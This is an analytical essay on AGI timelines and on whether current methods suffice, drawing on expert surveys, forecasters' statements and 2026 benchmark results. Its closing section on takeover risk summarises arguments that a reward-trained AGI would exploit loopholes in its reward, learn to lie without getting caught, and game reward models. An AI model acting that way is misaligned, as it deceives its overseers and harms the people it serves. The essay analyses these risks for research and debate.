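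The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is based on 150 to 260 people who chose that topic. They also answered before GPT-5 came out, and some may have changed their minds since.

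Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a verdict on scaling LLMs. AAAI asked more broadly about scaling current approaches, but a person can doubt that this will work without thinking that AGI requires a new idea. When AAAI asked how much of a system would have to use symbolic techniques to reach human-level reasoning, 62% of those who answered said at least half. Symbolic AI is decades old, so if engineers could reach AGI by combining it with neural networks in some known way, the path would be prosaic by the new-idea test. Some of the 76% may therefore expect a prosaic path, though nobody can tell how many.

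The survey question didn't specify a date, although people who expect AGI to take a long time often cite the survey. Someone who answered "likely" could have been thinking of three more years of scaling or fifty. Byrnes and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would presumably both have answered "very unlikely", yet Byrnes expects superintelligence between 2030 and 2050, while Benson-Tilsen's median for AGI is around 2075.

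Using dates from a different survey doesn't help. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, including some who had published at AAAI's conference. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047.

Even if both surveys had polled the same group, in which half expected AGI before 2047 and 76% doubted scaling, the results would fit a strong correlation between early dates and the prosaic path, no correlation, or a strong correlation in the opposite direction. At least 26% of the group would have to hold both views, but the share of doubters who expect AGI before 2047 could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. As that share rose from 34% to 66%, the share among everyone else would fall from 100% to zero.

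The dates are also very sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, the median moved by more than 69 years. An effect that large could easily hide any difference between people who believe in the prosaic path and people who don't.

### Surveys that asked about both

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked the same people about both path and date. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. They first asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could tick any number of approaches. About 40% ticked artificial neural networks, and 32.5% ticked methods "currently completely unknown", the closest option to a non-prosaic path. They then asked for the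 years by which such machines would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Müller and Bostrom asked about approaches partly to see whether people who favoured particular ones also gave different dates. They found no relevant correlations.

This is the only direct test among these surveys, and its result goes against the expected pattern, but the test was weak. An approach can contribute a great deal without being enough, and the same person could tick both neural networks and unknown methods. The dates for the 50% question also had a standard deviation of 153 years, because a few people chose years very far in the future. About 55 people ticked unknown methods and about 115 didn't. With groups that size, chance alone would often produce a gap of 25 years between the average dates, and a real gap of less than about 50 years would be hard to detect. Comparing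 medians would have been more sensitive.

Respondents also answered just after AlexNet appeared, so they had little reason to think neural networks would advance faster than other approaches. Without a fast prosaic path in mind, few of them had grounds to link the date of advanced AI to the path taken.

The Forecasting Research Institute could now run a better test, because it surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. In April and May 2026 it asked panelists when AGI would arrive and which factors would enable or block it by 2040. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates but doesn't break them down by factor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other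 forecasting questions, gave a median of 2047.

To meet the institute's threshold, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This high threshold explains part of the late date, but the panel's other answers suggest that its experts also expect slower progress than recent trends imply.

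The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about eight doublings, which would take roughly three to five years at recent rates. The median expert, however, expected AGI twenty years after the eight-hour milestone. The longer interval could reflect doubts about whether software tasks resemble other work, an expectation of slower growth in computing power, or a belief that current methods are missing something, though only the last of these is a view about the path.

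The 2030 date looks late. During the survey, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. At the pace of the past few years, models would reach eight hours in less than a year. Much of the panel's caution is therefore about how fast progress will continue, and an expert can share that caution and still think the path is prosaic.

### What prominent people have said

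Statements by individuals are easier to find than surveys. Most address only the date or only the path, but a few people have explained how they infer one from the other, and their reasoning is more informative than a list of positions.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, bases his view of the path to transformative AI on when it arrives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If it arrives in 2028, he expects the main technologies to be similar to today's. If it arrives in 2035, he thinks the core technologies of AI will probably have changed in major ways by then. He points out that transformers and LLMs didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

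Ord's beliefs therefore have the expected correlation, at least under the architecture test. He bases this correlation on how much the field changes in nine years, and he doesn't claim that current methods can't reach AGI. The transformer counts as a detail under the new-idea test, so he could expect very different systems in 2035 and still think they will come from a prosaic path.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, infers how close AGI is from how companies train their models. AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He thinks the companies' spending suggests they expect that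 models won't learn this way soon. He also quotes Beren Millidge, who had moved slightly toward longer timelines because the need for so much expensive training data implied that models "still lack the critical core of learning".

A commenter on Patel's essay accepted that models might lack this kind of learning but thought the date could still be early, because LLMs could help researchers find the missing idea. If that idea is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace of research, and LLMs take over nearly all of the coding in the meantime, the last 5 to 15 of those years might shrink to between one and three. Patel, however, finds it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated researchers for most of a century.

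Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has been one of the best-known people to predict an early date. In January 2025 he said that making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. A month later he put the latest plausible date at 2030. He listed only hardware and money as requirements, which implies a prosaic path, although he didn't explicitly rule out a new idea.

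The table below compares these positions with those of six other people. "Early" means a central estimate of 2035 or sooner. The entries for Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton come from interviews with Patel.

| Person | When stated | Date | Threshold | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Early: 2026 or 2027 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Prosaic, by implication |
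| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | Early: about a 50% chance by 2030 | AGI | Split: about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Borderline: about a decade away | AGI | Unclear: several hard but solvable gaps |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Early to late: 5 to 20 years away | AI that learns as well as a person | Non-prosaic: scaling alone will leave something important missing |
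| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Late: "the next decade or two" | Automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Unclear: needs continual learning |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Late: median 2038 | Transformative AI | New core technologies likely if it comes in 2035 |
| Ege Erdil | Quoted by Ord in 2026 | Late: median 2045 | Full automation of remote work | Not part of this forecast |
| Yann LeCun | Described by Alexander in 2026 | Not part of this statement | AGI | Deep learning, but not LLMs |
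| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | Not part of this statement | Human-like intelligence | Not LLMs, but learning from experience |

Amodei and Sutskever fit the expected pattern. Amodei gives the earliest date and expects the most prosaic path, while Sutskever, who thinks scaling alone won't be enough, gives a range that extends to about 2045. Hassabis fits less well, because he gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030 despite his doubts about the path. The two views are consistent if he expects researchers to find any missing idea quickly, or if most of his probability of AGI by 2030 comes from the half of cases in which no idea is missing.

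The uncertain entries in the path column matter because a late date or opposition to scaling LLMs doesn't necessarily imply a non-prosaic path. Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, much as models got better at picking up a task from examples in a prompt after GPT-3. He thinks human-level performance may take another 5 to 10 years, but he doesn't expect one decisive breakthrough, so his path could be late and prosaic. Sutton opposes scaling LLMs and prefers reinforcement learning from experience, but that doesn't settle whether his approach needs a fundamentally new idea.

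A different threshold can also move someone from one side of the table to the other. Ord reports that Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role, which would put Patel on the early side. Patel's answers could differ because of different definitions, a change of mind or a more casual choice of words.

A single year is also a poor summary of what someone believes. Forethought presents Ord's forecast as a wide distribution, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. Someone with his beliefs could truthfully warn that AI might transform the world in a few years, or say that it will more likely take 10 to 20. Ord thinks much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people stressing different parts of similar distributions. Those people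 could end up in opposite categories in the table.

### Who answers and who gets quoted

People who answer surveys are not a random sample of experts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of those invited from two AGI conferences replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek AI association's members. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the medians for the survey's other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The combined median was also 2040, so it depended heavily on who replied.

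AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and about one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined after reading the questions, which he thought were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction. If researchers who dislike such questions also tend to doubt that AGI is near, the survey's results will lean toward early dates. Researchers optimistic about the technology may also be more willing to answer. The size of both effects is unknown, and AAAI's respondents, mostly academics, could easily lean the other way.

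The selection of respondents can even create a correlation between date and path. Suppose researchers are most likely to answer a survey about AGI if they either expect it soon or feel strongly that LLMs won't lead to it. People who expect a slow prosaic path are in neither group, so few of them would reply. Late dates in the survey would then go mainly with doubts about LLMs, even if researchers as a whole showed no such pattern.

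Journalists quote a still smaller group. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 and found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, despite its prominence in the media. They didn't ask about timelines, but the result gives some idea of how far public debate can differ from opinion in the field. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed.

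The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a similar gap on dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This doesn't settle who is right, because company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else and the panel's forecasts for METR's tasks already look slow.

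Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". The obvious commercial interest is in predicting early, prosaic AGI, because a company that wants investors to pay for more chips benefits if they believe chips are most of what it needs. But critics of LLMs have commercial interests too, since Sutskever, LeCun and David Silver have all founded companies betting on other methods. They benefit if investors think LLMs will fall short, but not if investors think the alternative is fifty years away.

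These incentives would produce some correlation between date and path even if nobody had good evidence about either. Company leaders would tend to predict prosaic AGI in a few years, their challengers would predict non-prosaic AGI somewhat later, and very late dates would come mostly from people with no commercial stake. All of them may still be sincere, since people often start a company because they already believe in its approach, and Amodei's forecast should be judged on his reasons. But the pattern in the table is weaker evidence about AI than it would be if none of the forecasters had a stake.

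Their opinions aren't independent either. Patel's December essay cites Byrnes and Millidge, and it uses a calculation by Ord to argue that scaling up reinforcement learning will bring poor returns. Ord in turn cites Patel as an example of someone with a broad distribution over dates, which Patel had illustrated with a graph from Benjamin Todd. Patel also interviewed three of the other people in the table within about two months. Reading and arguing with one another helps them find mistakes, but when they agree, they may be repeating one argument that persuaded them all.

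## How new evidence changes both estimates

Because date and path are linked, a single piece of evidence can change a forecaster's estimates of both. In the worked example, the forecaster gives *S* (current methods suffice for AGI) a 50% chance. The forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 60% chance if *S* is true and a 10% chance if it is false, which averages to 35% overall. These figures and the probabilities derived from them below are invented.

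Suppose a new model passes a test, and this result is twice as likely if *S* is true as if *S* is false. The odds on *S* rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so the forecaster's belief in *S* rises from 50% to 67%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 becomes 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 10%, or 43%, and the median date moves from 2034 to 2032.

"Twice as likely" could mean 80% against 40%, or 20% against 10%. A pass raises belief in *S* to 67% in both cases, but a fail lowers it to 25% in the first and only to 47% in the second. Before the test, it helps to write down the chance of a pass if *S* is true and the chance if it is false. Someone who counts the passes and ignores the fails will grow more confident in *S* whether or not it is true.

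### Years without AGI

Each year that passes without AGI is also evidence against *S*. The chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2030 is 40% if *S* is true and 90% if it is false. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster's belief in *S* therefore falls from 50% to 40/(40 + 90), or 31%.

| No AGI by the end of | Chance of this if *S* is true | Chance if *S* is false | Belief in *S* | Chance of AGI in the next five years |
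|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 90% | 31% | 35% |
| 2035 | 15% | 70% | 18% | 24% |

A forecaster who reached 2031 and still gave *S* a 50% probability would put the chance of AGI in the next five years at 42%. Lowering the probability of *S* reduces that chance to 35%.

The reader who replied to Greenblatt proposed a similar test, using the automation of AI research instead of AGI. This milestone is probably easier to reach, so missing it would be stronger evidence against *S*. If automation by the end of 2032 has an 80% chance when *S* is true and a 30% chance when it is false (these numbers are also invented), then missing that date would lower the belief in *S* to 22%, compared with 27% if AGI had not arrived by then.

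Abram Demski made much the same argument in his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If nothing "crazy" has happened by about 2030, he would take that as some evidence against deep learning, and the evidence would be stronger the more he had expected superintelligence by then. But he added that if investors lost interest in 2029, superintelligence might still be only one training run away, at ten times the scale. A slowdown for safety reasons would also weaken this evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has abandoned the planned rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, and that AI executives are calling for slower research.

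The test is therefore much more informative if developers have kept scaling up. In the slow-scaling version of the example, where *S* gives only a 35% chance of AGI by 2030, reaching 2031 without AGI lowers the probability of *S* to 42%, rather than 31%.

### GPT-3 and the stall of 2024

GPT-3 was the first big surprise in favour of scaling. It was mostly a larger GPT-2, yet it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2016, Demski privately gave deep learning a 50% chance of being the right paradigm for AGI. If it was, he expected AGI based on language to come first. When LLMs appeared, he was so surprised and confused that he decided his real probability had been much lower.

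Benson-Tilsen had also expected machines this fluent to understand more. He thinks most people saw a machine hold a conversation and concluded that it was surprisingly intelligent, but failed to conclude that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. The second conclusion weakens the first, because a test that a system can pass without general intelligence is poor evidence of it. Dwarkesh Patel admits to a similar mistake in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work.

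Other evidence from these years supported the sceptics. ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's first set of puzzles, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Scores barely rose as models grew larger over four years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to remarks by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024).

In late 2024, press reports claimed that pretraining had stalled because larger models were no longer bringing the gains developers expected. OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. In December it announced the successor, o3, which scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its most expensive setting. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to change.

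The puzzle scores counted against the claim that larger pretraining runs are enough for AGI, while o3 supported a different claim, that known methods, including reinforcement learning, are enough. Chollet could keep criticizing the first claim without contradicting himself, and in his talk abstract *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He also had a harder test ready, ARC-AGI-2, which requires combining several rules. According to the news site The Decoder, o3 got barely 1–2% on it.

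The release of o1 changed Demski's mind about timelines. He had worried that AI companies were too committed to one method to try another when it stopped producing results, and he took o1 as a sign that they weren't. The scenario *AI 2027* then persuaded him that LLMs don't need to improve steadily at everything. If they keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, their other skills can catch up later.

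He explains the technical side as a series of rising limits. A model trained only to predict human text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises that limit to the quality people can recognise, which is higher than the quality they can produce. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check raises it again, because nobody has to write or judge them.

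Demski mainly learned that companies adapt, which makes early AGI more likely on either path. If *S* is false, companies that switch methods quickly will also quickly adopt the missing idea once somebody has it. His change of mind is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect it from current methods.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The third ARC test came out in 2026. It puts a model into a simple game it has never seen, with no instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. The result is unusually useful because sceptics had stated their position in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report published that January, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still fundamentally limited to areas their knowledge covered.

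Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The scoring heavily penalizes extra steps. A model that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 gets 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

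ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. This memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the better memory even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI had found something similar in July, when it reported the effect of the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

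The fair comparison between models is 62.7% against 7.8%, since both scores come from the standard harness. For the path, the higher number may be more relevant, because *S* claims that known methods suffice, and ordinary software that stores a model's earlier reasoning is a known method. Chollet has objected that the intelligence in elaborate harnesses belongs to the people who wrote them. This is a good objection to a harness designed around particular games. It has less force against a general memory feature, because any developer can use the feature, according to TNW, and because people also remember their last move when they play.

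A high score was consistent with some of what Chollet had predicted. He thought developers had beaten ARC-AGI-2 partly by "preemptive brute forcing", or guessing every possible type of task in advance and training on it. In a *Fast Company* interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he expected the same for ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense. Brute force explains Astra's efficiency less well, because the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But extensive practice on similar games might produce that efficiency, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to rule this out.

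The forum member who posted the quotation predicted that Chollet would respond to high scores by accusing companies of gaming the test. Instead, he brought his AGI forecast forward and said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He could change the date without deciding that current methods are enough.

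Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and planned with them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. If believers in scaling and their best-known critic both think Astra's result confirms their views, it does little to show which of them is right.

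We would learn more from knowing how Astra acquired this habit. If it emerged from training, known methods produced an ability that Marcus thought LLMs lacked. If OpenAI's engineers built in symbolic machinery, the approach he recommended worked. But symbolic AI is also a known method, so either explanation would favour *S* as defined here, though only the first would favour LLMs in particular.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. It seems reasonable to treat Astra's score as roughly twice as likely if *S* is true as if it is false. A much larger ratio would be hard to defend, because one leading sceptic expected high scores and another welcomed how Astra got them.

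### Mathematics and AI research

Progress in mathematics has been about as dramatic. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. OpenAI now reports a score of 98% for Astra, and Epoch AI's own figure is 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Few people on either side expected this so soon. But critics such as Benson-Tilsen had already complained that LLMs look strongest on tasks that are easy to score, so the result is stronger evidence about how fast AI is progressing than about which path will lead to advanced AI.

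Unsolved problems are a better test, because no one can train a model on the answer. In 2025 Demski found that when he asked LLMs to prove something new, they usually gave a plausible argument that assumed its conclusion. Newer versions made the same mistake in ways that were harder to spot. OpenAI now credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. If the proof is sound, at least one current model has overcome the weakness Demski described.

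Success is still rare, though. Astra solved five of 68 open problems at least once, and all its attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computation. Benson-Tilsen could also reply that a proof built from existing concepts isn't the kind of creativity he means. Demski thinks LLMs might eventually reach most of what follows from combining existing human knowledge, which he considers a high limit and already dangerous. Solving old conjectures fits that view well, but it doesn't settle whether AGI needs more than such combinations.

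AI companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

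Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how it treated some of the runs. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post.

Even if the companies' figures are right, they affect the timeline estimate more than the estimate of which path leads to AGI. AI that can run experiments well would speed up scaling, but it would also help people look for a missing idea. In the earlier version of the worked example where LLMs help find that idea, the chance of AGI by 2030 if *S* is false rises from 10% to 34%. A forecaster who still gives *S* 50% would put the overall chance at 47%. This changes the timeline estimate more than the twofold test result did, even though the forecaster's belief about the path stays the same.

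### Continual learning, data and reliability

The main evidence against *S* is that some familiar weaknesses have persisted through several generations of models. The most important is probably the lack of continual learning. Released models still have frozen weights, as Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains. The article says that companies will soon change this and that safety concerns are probably holding them back. Patel predicted in December 2025 that a company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that it would fall well short of the human level.

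Researchers have had some small-scale success with models that change their own weights. Mint describes a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and uses them to update its weights. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set went on to solve over 70%. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a best gain of 6.6 percentage points on held-out mathematics problems. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

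These edits are far from learning a job, because every session started again from the original weights and the gains didn't accumulate. Accumulating them is the hard part, because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, who thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, has founded a company to work on this problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and his colleagues already have.

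But models may not need to learn as people do. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that training across enough varied tasks could teach models to handle a new job by taking notes as they go. The commenter also proposes judging a company's AI systems as a group. If the group needs a thousand times more data than a person but has tens of thousands of copies gathering it, it can still learn faster. Gathering data this way wouldn't work for something like winning a war, because the copies can't each practice on a separate war.

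The evidence on data efficiency is mixed. Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than most people, but it had first trained on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. Demski notes that larger models generally learn more from the same data, so part of the gap might close with scale. Researchers at Tel Aviv and Stanford have trained a model on sequences that another model generated as exercises. Buș (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își schimbă regulile de învățare*, reports that the trained model's predictions of language, images and DNA improved with more computation. The exercises can't teach facts about the world, but they might let a model learn more from real data afterwards.

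Reliability has improved less than the headline scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that involves automating multi-step workflows. TNW adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Patel complained in 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted but useful only as fast as pessimists predicted. Astra fits this description fairly well, though 41% on long workflows may only mean that the technology is immature.

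Patel defends sceptics who change their definition of AGI after each advance, because he thinks every advance has shown that human work involves more than people realised. He expects that by 2030 there will be great progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and that he will still be explaining what else is missing. He may well be right, but if sceptics can always name another missing ability, no result can refute their view. They can avoid this problem by specifying in advance which abilities would count, and by when.

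### When each obstacle falls to a small change

The same progress can be read as evidence for either path. Developers have overcome one obstacle after another by adding human ratings, then checkable rewards, then better memory. This could mean that known methods keep working, or that pretraining kept failing and developers repeatedly needed new ideas.

The new-idea test settles most of these cases. Reinforcement learning counts as prosaic, and storing earlier reasoning is ordinary engineering, so the changes so far favour *S*. Sutton's cure for forgetting would also favour *S* if it works, because his algorithm already exists. Continual learning would then arrive by a prosaic path with help from Sutton, who opposes scaling LLMs.

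People can call each change a new paradigm, but they then have to base their timelines on how often such changes occur. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024, 22 months apart. If advances of that size are new paradigms and AGI needs three more after o1, the same pace would bring AGI in March 2030. It is inconsistent to count o1 as a new paradigm when arguing that scaling fails, but then estimate the wait for the next paradigm from how often rarer advances, such as the transformer, occur.

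A run of successes can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose there are ten obstacles between today's models and AGI, and that if *S* is false, exactly one of them needs a new idea. If developers worked on them in random order, there would then be a 50% chance that known methods would solve the first five. Five successes would therefore be twice as likely if *S* is true, which again raises the belief from 50% to 67%. But developers usually start with whatever looks easiest. If they always do, and the obstacle that needs a new idea looks hardest, they reach it last. Known methods then solve the first nine whether or not *S* is true, so nine successes leave the belief at 50%.

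So we should consider which obstacles developers have overcome, as well as how many. Critics objected to frozen weights before reasoning models existed, and they still do. If developers solve this problem with known techniques, the forecaster should move much further toward *S* than after another record in mathematics.

### Observations that would discriminate

The most useful observations are ones that the two sides can specify in advance and expect to disagree about. The table lists some candidates, with the main factor that could make each one hard to interpret.

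| Observation | If *S* is true | If *S* is false | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model keeps improving at one job for months | Likely within a few years | Unlikely until someone finds the idea | The method might itself be a new idea |
| Companies stop buying a separate training environment for each skill | Likely once models learn on the job | Unlikely while LLMs lead | They might simply run out of money |
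| Models improve as fast on work that only people can judge as on work a computer can score | Likely | The gap persists | Judging such work is slow and subjective |
| A system trained without human text beats LLMs at useful work | Possible, if known methods are enough | Likely once someone finds the idea | Success alone doesn't reveal whether the idea was new |
| People still do most AI research after a hundredfold increase in effective compute | Unlikely | Likely | Companies might restrict AI for safety |

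Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have already committed themselves to a list of ten criteria for judging AI, and Marcus thinks Astra may meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The list is a useful check on claims that AGI has arrived. It is less useful for judging whether current methods will lead to AGI, because we would also expect a low count if those methods suffice but need several more years.

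In the best-known bet about methods, the machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush disagree about whether a "Transformer-like" model will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. A copy of *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's prediction market on the bet, shows 64%, while Metaculus forecasters went from 90% in an early snapshot to the 98% given above. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers after deciding that researchers would work on reinforcement learning and mostly stop looking for new architectures. The bet's wording also favors transformers, because some rival architectures are mathematically similar enough that a judge might accept them as "Transformer-like".

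The bet has clear terms and a deadline, but its outcome will be weak evidence about the path, because transformers will probably still lead in January even if AGI needs a new idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives *S* a 50% chance, and gives transformers a 97% chance of winning if *S* is true and 93% if it is false. A win for transformers would raise the forecaster's belief in *S* to 51%, and a loss would lower it to 30%. That drop would be too large if the winner were merely a more efficient network.

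## How the path affects the danger

Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems seize control from humanity, given that somebody builds AGI. Even if we knew that AGI would arrive in 2032, the path to it could affect this risk, because an AGI made by scaling LLMs and one made with a newly discovered learning algorithm might have different goals, appear with different amounts of warning, and respond differently to today's safety methods.

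### Learning from people or from reward

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe", partly because LLMs start by learning from human text. This text gives a model a deep understanding of human values, so developers can train it fairly easily to act on them. It would probably be much harder to teach human goals to a system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft.

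An AI can understand people's values without sharing them, as a con artist does. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives a more detailed reason to think that learning from text helps. When an LLM is pretrained on text in which a certain word comes next, it becomes more likely to produce that word in the same context, so its observations turn directly into behavior. If people in the training text usually help a stranger who asks for directions, the model will tend to help too, without needing a motive.

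Byrnes thinks today's LLMs get about 99% of their competence this way. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof, using figures he calls somewhat made up. An untrained network might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. The total improvement is about 49.5 factors of ten, and pretraining supplies 47 of them, or about 95%. The later stages mostly pick out behaviour that pretraining already made possible.

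A brain-like AGI would not imitate people so directly. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what the queue is for, but joins it only if they want ice cream. People do often copy one another, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts that make them want to fit in. An AGI without those instincts could understand people very well and use that understanding only to get what it wanted.

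The AI's goals would come mainly from its reward function, the code that scores how well things are going. Game-playing programs have long found loopholes in such code. One paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that a more capable learner would treat harmless-sounding goals the same way. If it got reward whenever people were happy, it might drug them by force. If it lost reward for lying, it would learn to avoid getting caught, because programmers can only penalise the lies they notice.

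Developers could try to close the loopholes by having people rate the system's behaviour, as they do with LLMs. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the LLM to maximise

reward model's score − *β* × distance from the pretrained model.

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the LLM's outputs have changed, and *β* sets how heavily to penalise the change. Without the penalty, the LLM tends to find bad outputs that the reward model scores highly, such as one word repeated many times. Staying close to the pretrained model makes sense because that model already behaves fairly well. A brain-like learner starts with no useful behaviour to stay close to. Byrnes therefore thinks that developers would have to optimise it hard against the reward model, and that a capable system would get high scores by doing something worse than producing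 gibberish.

Humans seem to be a counterexample to this argument, because on Byrnes's account they learn from reward, yet most of them aren't ruthless. He answers that evolution built compassion into the brain's reward function, perhaps with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and he is trying to find them. He predicts that brain-like AGI will be ruthless if developers build it before anyone finds them.

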